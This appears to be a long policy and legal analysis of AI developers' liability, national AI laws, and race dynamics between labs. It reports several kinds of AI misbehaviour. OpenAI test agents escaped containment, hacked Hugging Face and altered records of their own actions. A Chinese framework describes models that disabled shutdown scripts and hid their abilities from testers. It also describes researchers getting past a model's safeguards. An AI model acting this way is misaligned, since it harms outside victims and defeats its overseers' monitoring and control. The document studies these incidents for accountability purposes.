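The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed that complaint in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two companies in Elon Musk's SpaceX group, which now includes xAI. The nonprofits also describe a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data, both involving Anthropic's models. None of the four incidents that open their complaint involves Google, Meta or SpaceX.

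The nonprofits base much of their argument on what the companies' leaders have said about AI in general, including Dario Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". The nonprofits argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway. This serious charge treats five developers with different models, tests and records as if they had made one decision. The nonprofits may also have trouble getting a court to hear their case, because private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

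### Whether OpenAI was reckless

There is strong evidence that OpenAI staff knew about earlier incidents. By July 5, staff with the authority to take systems offline knew that agents in a hacking test had seized control of an internal service. An internal team had also seen agents reach the internet in May. It isn't established whether anyone connected these facts before the tests resumed on July 7, and OpenAI suggests that nobody did. If so, its leaders may not have consciously disregarded the danger to outsiders, though someone else in their position might have found that danger obvious.

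The risk was substantial because the tests involved hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills and few safeguards, and the agents had already got past their restrictions more than once. The damage to Hugging Face was limited, but the staff who restarted the tests had no way to ensure that the agents would choose a target able to defend itself. A hospital, for example, might not have noticed the attack until its systems failed.

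OpenAI took precautions. It had checked the test environment, repaired the flaws it found in early July, and reported one of them to the software's maker. The agents then escaped through another flaw that nobody had known about. But the company was relying on a barrier that had just failed, and it left out a second safeguard that would have been easy to add. It already used monitors that read agents' reasoning on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it hadn't applied them to these tests.

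OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since the company improved the monitors after studying this attack, but an older monitor would still have been better than none. OpenAI was not the only developer with weak controls. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems or written instructions to control models during testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

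OpenAI had a good reason to run the tests, since it can't choose safeguards without knowing how well a model can hack. That justifies testing with good containment, but it doesn't explain why the tests had to resume two days after staff discovered the takeover. OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update to its first announcement of the incident that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack, so it apparently had no launch of these models to hurry for.

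On this evidence OpenAI was negligent. It may also have been reckless under American civil law, if the facts its staff had made the danger obvious. The case for recklessness would become much stronger if OpenAI's internal records showed any of the following:

- The person who approved the restart on July 7 knew that agents had reached the internet in May.
- Someone proposed monitoring these tests, and a manager refused in order to save time or computing power.
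- Many of the 80 losses of control happened before July, affected outside systems and came to managers' attention.
- Managers discouraged staff from reporting such incidents, which could amount to wilful blindness.

Other facts would point towards negligence alone. The team that saw the agents online in May might have told nobody with authority over later tests. The staff who repaired the environment might have checked it carefully and believed it would contain the agents. OpenAI would then have been badly organised and wrongly confident. In Germany or China, that would probably be negligence even if the staff had recognised the danger.

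OpenAI couldn't use the same defence again, because its leaders have known since July 20 that unmonitored agents in a hacking test can attack another company. Every other developer could read about it the next day. If another developer now runs a comparable model in a similar test without monitoring, it will find it hard to argue that the danger wasn't obvious.

### Whether similar incidents would become public

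Hugging Face, an AI company, used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct what the agents had done. A small clinic or a town council might never notice such an attack, or might blame an ordinary criminal. Even Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it announced the attack. It had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its records, but the two companies made the connection only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and called Hugging Face.

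Outsiders also exposed the agents on the German wiki. A research group called the Nightingale collective identified them, and others then found 12 more affected sites, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without telling the public, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The company replied that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a conventional security breach (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). The industry does lack such a standard, but OpenAI could still have told the wiki's owners. OpenAI's public log now covers about a third of the incidents that California says the company admitted.

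Similar incidents in China or Europe could easily stay secret. A developer there might not monitor its agents closely enough to notice one, and if it did, might have no duty to tell the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that even Europe's reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The best-known cases involve American companies, but this may be because those companies have the most capable agents, search their records more thoroughly or face more journalists and prosecutors. It doesn't show that Chinese developers, European developers or Google test more safely.

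Candour hurt OpenAI here too, because its technical report contains much of the best evidence against the company. But the publicity also did some good, as Anthropic and Meta reported their own incidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and other companies could learn what to look for.

American pilots who promptly report accidentally breaking a rule to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. AI developers could get similar protection for near misses, provided they told everyone affected and published how many tests they ran, how often agents exceeded their limits and how they searched for such cases. The protection should end if a developer keeps running the same test without fixing the problem it reported.

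## What governments require, and when a government is itself at fault

Since 2023, several governments have written into law promises that AI developers once made voluntarily. These laws help show what a careful developer would do. They also help in judging the governments themselves, because a government, like a company, can know of a danger and fail to act.

### The main duties

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

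| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish test summaries; report serious incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Severe risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Severe risk |
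| European Union, AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Severe risk, among others |
| China, generative AI measures | Pass a security assessment and file the service before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Content |
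| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models; tell users when they are dealing with AI | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Both |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Cooperate with government policy | None with power to fine | None | Promoting AI |

Britain isn't in the table because it has relied on voluntary agreements, under which its AI Security Institute tests models before release.

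### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, these larger companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their tests for catastrophic risk and state how much outsiders were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models that their own staff use.

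California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The limit for industrial disasters set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive starts at almost the same toll but, unlike California's law, includes a maximum probability.

The definition covers only three kinds of event: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its operators' control. If a criminal used a model to attack a chain of hospitals and directed it at each step, the attack would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, although this is the danger that worried people most about GLM-5.3.

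California lets developers disregard information from a model if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't dismiss its model's advice on making weapons by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. This limits what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. This definition is also narrow. The theft of weights and most losses of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. It might have counted as a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, because some of the agents altered records of their own actions. But that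 category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

The law's maximum penalty is $1 million, about what one day's delay cost BP on the Deepwater Horizon. The law also lets developers decide what to promise in their frameworks, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. xAI dropped specific thresholds from its framework in 2025, which would have reduced its exposure under a law like this one.

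New York's RAISE Act will resemble California's law because of amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so delaying a formal finding doesn't extend the deadline. Large developers will also pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact before they develop or run a frontier model in New York. Injured people can't sue under the act, but they keep any rights they have under older laws.

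No federal law imposes comparable duties. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for examining the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but developers take part voluntarily, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Congress had three main proposals before it in early December and had passed none. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's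 *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the severe risks they find.

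Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and run its own tests, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million.

Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

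6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, though the model was close to the frontier at the time. Newer models generally use more computing power, but a developer that finds a way to train with less could still stay below both thresholds. The Commission can still designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. California can only revise its definition, which a state department must review every year.

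A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires them to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. This comes closer than any American law to the risk thresholds that other industries use, although the developer still chooses the threshold.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. A company may refuse to sign and comply with the Act in another way. But the Act's duties apply to everyone who offers such a model in the EU, so a company that refuses should be able to explain what it does instead.

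The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The new law postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. It did not postpone the duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

### China

China's binding rules came earlier than the American and European ones, but they mainly address content. Measures in force since August 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities before launch.

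The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, including undermining "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial ethics and violations of privacy, but not loss of control. Companies must show, for example, that their model refuses at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. The measures don't apply to models that companies use only internally, so they would not have covered tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack.

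TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals with severe risk directly. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. It describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, models that hid their abilities from testers, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last of these closely matches OpenAI's incident, though the framework names no company.

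TC260 is equally direct about the dangers of open weights. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards.

But the framework is guidance. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies, not a compulsory law. A Chinese developer could ignore its advice on loss of control without breaking any AI-specific rule, but launching a chatbot that failed the content assessment would be illegal. The framework also calls promoting innovation the first priority, in the same sentence that gives development and security equal weight.

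China still lacked a comprehensive AI law in November 2026, when the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that the government would speed up work on one. Legal scholars have written drafts, but these have no legal force, and it isn't clear whether the law will require tests for severe risk.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets other criteria, the Act requires its developer to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to monitor for safety incidents. The Act also has rules on labelling AI-generated content. The fines are tiny, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea, so officials have someone to question.

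Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it relies on their wish to avoid bad publicity to get them to comply. This may work with large companies that have a reputation in Japan to protect, but it gives officials little power over a foreign developer whose model weights people have already downloaded.

### What breaking or obeying the law proves

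In 1920 New York's highest court ruled on the death of a man whose buggy was hit by a car at night. He was driving without the lights the law required, and in *Martin v. Herzog* Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that doing so without an excuse was itself negligence. Courts in many American states still follow this rule, while California's courts presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent unless they show otherwise.

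The rule applies only if the broken law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and the breach helped to cause it. For example, SB 53 requires developers to list the languages that a new model supports. If a company forgot to do so and its agent then broke into a hospital, the missing list would be irrelevant to the break-in. But the breach would be directly relevant if the company had promised in its framework to monitor its agents and didn't.

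Breaking a rule is also weaker evidence of recklessness than of negligence, because a company can do it without realising. The strongest evidence would be a breach of the company's own framework. If managers set a limit on dangerous abilities, received a test result above it and released the model without the promised safeguards, the company's own documents would supply much of the evidence for the first and third elements.

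Obeying the law is a weaker defence than companies often think. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California motorway, another car hit it from behind, and its fuel tank caught fire. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. No federal standard for rear-end collisions applied to the car. But Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and Ford could have fixed it for a few dollars per car. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages because it found enough evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the danger.

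Like Ford, AI developers could easily obey the law and still be reckless. A Chinese company might pass the content assessment with a model that its engineers know can hack into hospitals. An American company might satisfy SB 53 while ignoring attacks in which a person directs the model, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk excludes them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act expressly leave developers' other legal duties in place.

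Compliance deserves more weight when a regulator has examined the particular danger. If the AI Office saw a developer's full test results, asked hard questions about hacking and accepted the safeguards, that would be good evidence that the developer had taken care. Publishing a framework that no official has to approve is much weaker evidence.

### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government went beyond setting written duties for developers and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9. On June 12 the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The order was issued under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way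 to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, described the block as a reversal of US policy. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed the order that made government vetting voluntary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to clients titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the block an escalation in the use of export controls.

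The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

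If Anthropic's results are right, the order took nothing away from criminals, who could have used other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. But officials who learn that someone has bypassed the safeguards on a very capable hacking model can't always wait for a complete analysis. Stopping access for 18 days did some harm, but the decision could be reversed.

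The form of the order is harder to defend. It used nationality to decide who could use the model, but an American criminal who knew the technique would have been as dangerous as a foreign one. Officials probably chose export controls because Congress had given them no power to stop a release simply because it was unsafe. Anthropic argued that the government should have that power, under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

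The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company agreed to offer it temporarily only to customers the government had approved, AP reported. Less than two weeks later, the same model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A limit on customers could not have prevented this, because the model was running inside OpenAI's own test environment.

### A state's duty to prevent harm abroad

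International law has no offence of recklessness by a state. The closest rule is the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries. This duty is more like negligence, because a state can breach it without intending or accepting any harm.

The duty grew out of a few cases. From 1896 a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, even though a private company owned it. It ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

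In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel* case the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible in 1949, because it had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had warned no one. The court accepted that controlling a territory doesn't prove knowledge of everything that happens there. But it allowed judges to rely more on inference, since other countries can't easily gather evidence inside that territory. Outsiders who judge a secretive AI developer have much the same difficulty gathering evidence.

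In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed on a river it shares with Argentina. The court held that a diligent state must enforce its rules as well as adopt them, and must assess a project's effects in advance if the project might do significant harm across the border. Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river unlawfully. In 2025 the court applied this duty of diligence to climate change and advised that a state can breach it by failing to regulate private companies.

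The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on hazardous activities in 2001 that fit AI quite well. They cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm or a low probability of causing disaster. Under the articles, a state should require authorisation before such activities begin, assess their risks, notify countries that might be harmed and warn them at once in an emergency. Governments have never turned the draft into a treaty.

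### Why the duty is hard to apply to AI

Most of these cases are about physical pollution. The Commission's draft covers only harm with physical consequences, which would include a pandemic but perhaps not the theft of a bank's records. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. The group called this a voluntary norm, and governments still disagree about whether it is also a binding duty.

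Cause and effect are also harder to trace with AI than they were at Trail, where investigators could follow the fumes to a particular farm. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, a Brazilian adapts them on a rented server in Ireland, and a gang uses the result to attack a hospital in Kenya. China may have failed to regulate the release, and Brazil and Ireland may have failed to stop the attack. A court would have to decide how much each government knew and how much it could have done.

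Even a good case might never reach a court, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. France withdrew its general acceptance in 1974, the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. Nearly all the developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are based in these three countries.

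The duty is still useful outside court, because it covers roughly the same questions as the four elements. It also varies with a government's means, so other countries can fairly expect more from a government with skilled evaluators and power over the leading companies than from one with neither.

### The American record

The US government knows about the risk of cyberattack in detail. CAISI has tested both American and Chinese models, and officials thought Fable 5 was dangerous enough to remove within days. The government can also act, because most of the leading developers are under its jurisdiction.

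The United States has been inconsistent in its precautions. CAISI's tests are valuable, and California has passed a binding law. But federal vetting is voluntary, and the federal government published no criteria for its one forceful intervention. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration argued that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. That is a fair reason to replace state laws with a national one, but a poor reason to attack them while no federal law provides similar protection.

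The June order protected Americans' computers by cutting off foreigners. Due diligence, however, concerns harm that leaves the United States. A federal duty to test dangerous models and contain them during testing would protect both Americans and foreigners. After the Hugging Face attack and the reported access to an Australian health database, officials would find it hard to claim they couldn't have foreseen the need for such a duty.

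### The Chinese record

Framework 3.0, from the Chinese government's own standards committee, describes loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks and the removal of safeguards from open models, so the government can't plead ignorance of these risks. It can also hardly argue that checks before release are impractical, because it already checks AI services before launch and can require a chatbot to refuse 95% of forbidden questions. This puts it in an unusually good position to act. Adding tests for hacking and biological weapons would take expertise and time, but officials wouldn't have to invent a new system.

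China's rules are weakest on open-weight models. The binding rules protect people in China who use a public service, but they do little for people abroad who are attacked by someone using a downloaded model. The framework's advice on open models could help, but it is voluntary.

China's government does care about severe risk. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, points to tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases, and explains them as part of a competition that Beijing expects to last a decade. In October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered new Chinese export controls on AI, though it concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. But the government enforces rules on content much more firmly than rules on catastrophic risk.

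### The European record

Europe has the strongest law on severe risk, but under the ICJ's pulp mill ruling, governments must also enforce the rules they adopt. Mistral, which is subject to the European law, got the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. That doesn't yet prove weak enforcement, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026 and the AI Office gained its powers only in August. If Mistral still publishes no framework or severe-risk tests in a year, the AI Office should be able to explain why it accepted that.

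European governments also bear less responsibility, since their developers trail the leaders. These governments control access to a large market, which gives them some influence over American companies, but they can't recall open weights or inspect a laboratory in Beijing. It would be fair to blame the EU for not using its powers over a model that companies sell in Europe, but not for a release it had no power to stop.

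On this evidence, both the American and Chinese governments have done less than their knowledge and means require. Recklessness is a more serious charge, and the case for it is weaker because both have taken real precautions and officials can reasonably disagree about how a new law would affect a technology that also saves lives. The case would be much stronger against a government that learned a particular model posed a specific, severe danger, had the power to stop or delay its release, and let the release go ahead to keep up with the other country.

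### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the American nor the Chinese government can protect its people from AI accidents on its own, so a diligent one would at least talk to the other. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little more had followed by the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. By then, Anthropic's Mythos had put AI safety back on the agenda, as ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* noted.

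The two countries started a dialogue on AI that month, and Xi and Trump held another summit in the autumn. Fudan University (2026) credited the May meeting with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations accepted that the risks would eventually require cooperation, but thought China had little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. A Chinese critic could answer that the United States is also a difficult partner, because its own safety policy reversed within ten days.

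A working channel for the United States and China to report incidents to each other would probably do more good than a broad statement of principles, and it wouldn't require much trust. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and disabled a power grid in China, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack and retaliate. A quick message explaining that it was an accident, with technical details Chinese engineers could check, might prevent that.

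Nuclear power provides a precedent for requiring governments to report accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union told the world nothing until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The United States and China both belong to it.

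Some Chinese institutions have proposed going further. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the Cyberspace Administration, that called for shared early warnings and emergency protocols. The protocols would let countries suspend risky experiments and stop a model's deployment when they identified a catastrophic risk. American officials should test how serious the offer is, for instance by proposing a joint exercise.

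However, a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI didn't connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and many escapes don't count as incidents. In China, a developer testing a model internally might have no clear duty to report that the model had attacked someone abroad. For a hotline between Washington and Beijing to work, each government would first have to require its own developers to monitor their tests and report an escape within hours.

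## How competition changes developers' choices

A developer that delays a model to make it safer bears most of the losses from the delay, because customers, investors and researchers may move to a rival. Much of the benefit goes to other people, such as patients whose hospital might otherwise have been hacked. Each company therefore has a reason to reduce its precautions, and a stronger one if it expects its rivals to reduce theirs, even though they may all end up worse off than if they had all kept their precautions.

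### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, put this reasoning into mathematics. In their race, several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one matters. The race has four ingredients:

- **n** is the number of developers.
- **c** is a developer's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
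- **s** is the level of safety a developer chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the AI works safely if that developer wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- **e** is enmity, or how much developers mind losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which each developer has a level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a developer down, so the winner is the one with the highest score after subtracting its safety level from its capability. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other developer, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. When capability can vary widely between developers, it affects who wins more than risk-taking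 does.

Suppose that no developer knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer can improve on by changing only its own. In this one, every developer chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

Take two developers with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, both starting at complete safety. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, so its expected value rises by about 0.0067. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the developer has a reason to reduce safety, and so does its competitor.

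As both developers keep cutting safety, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop at s = 0.75, where the gain from another cut (0.0067 × 0.75 = 0.005) equals the loss from the added risk. Each developer still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 25%, and each developer's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping μ at 1.5. The percentages are chances of disaster. They illustrate the logic and are not forecasts.

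| Developers and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in this model because a developer's own risk-taking lowers its payoff only when it would have won anyway. With five developers, that happens a fifth of the time, so the same small cut in safety lowers its expected payoff by 0.002 instead of 0.005. Adding rivals can reduce the danger in one case, when each developer knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be skilled enough not to need to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which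 splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies also shifts effort towards speed.

Greater enmity (e) makes winning more important to developers. When e is only 0.5, two developers who know neither their own capability nor each other's have no reason to cut safety.

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because developers can use it to work out how much risk they need to take. If everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by being less careful. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. But the table shows that when enmity is low, knowing rivals' capabilities can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own.

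### Where real developers differ

Some of these assumptions fit AI badly. Developers in this race choose how safe to be only once and have a single finish line, whereas real developers release models every few months and can respond to one another.

As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the race model also assumes that a disaster hurts every developer equally. Human extinction would, but a cyberattack would mostly hurt people outside the AI companies, which gives developers less reason to be careful than the model assumes. On the other hand, the developer responsible might face lawsuits and lose customers to its rivals, which gives it more reason to be careful.

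Precautions do not always slow a company down. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did things outside its assigned tasks, which would also have made it a worse product.

Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) reach a different result by modeling two companies that can adjust their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and companies that care only about profit can hold back without a government requiring it. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

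Self-interest can restrain developers, but it may do so far too late for everyone else. Suppose two evenly matched companies' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research, which moves half as fast as they can. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both companies would earn more by holding back only if that risk were above about 10% a year. That is 1,000 times the highest risk of death that Britain's Health and Safety Executive accepts for the public. Companies that also cared about harm to other people would hold back sooner.

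*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simpler game. In this game, mutual caution can last only if a careless developer has at least a 52% chance of losing everything. Mutual carelessness can also last if that chance is below 92%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, fear of coming second makes both sides race, however terrible the catastrophe they risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

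These papers disagree mainly about how much a developer loses by coming second and whether rivals can see and respond to each other's moves. So far, AI developers have been able to survive coming second. Several companies sell similar models, and the lead changes hands. If recursive self-improvement gave one company a permanent lead, the more pessimistic view would become more plausible.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion about knowledge of rivals' progress. In their game, companies find it harder to hold back if they can hide new abilities until release, because a company can build a bigger secret lead before its rival responds. Their game seems closer to the industry, where developers watch one another and adjust. It supports letting outsiders inspect unreleased models, though publishing exactly how far ahead each company is could still encourage the others to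 take risks.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the clearest case of a developer rewriting a promise because of its rivals. The September 2023 original required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

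Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

The measures Anthropic recommends for every developer are close to those it plans to take itself for AI that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. They are much further apart for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong case that its security would stop even thieves backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the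 results.

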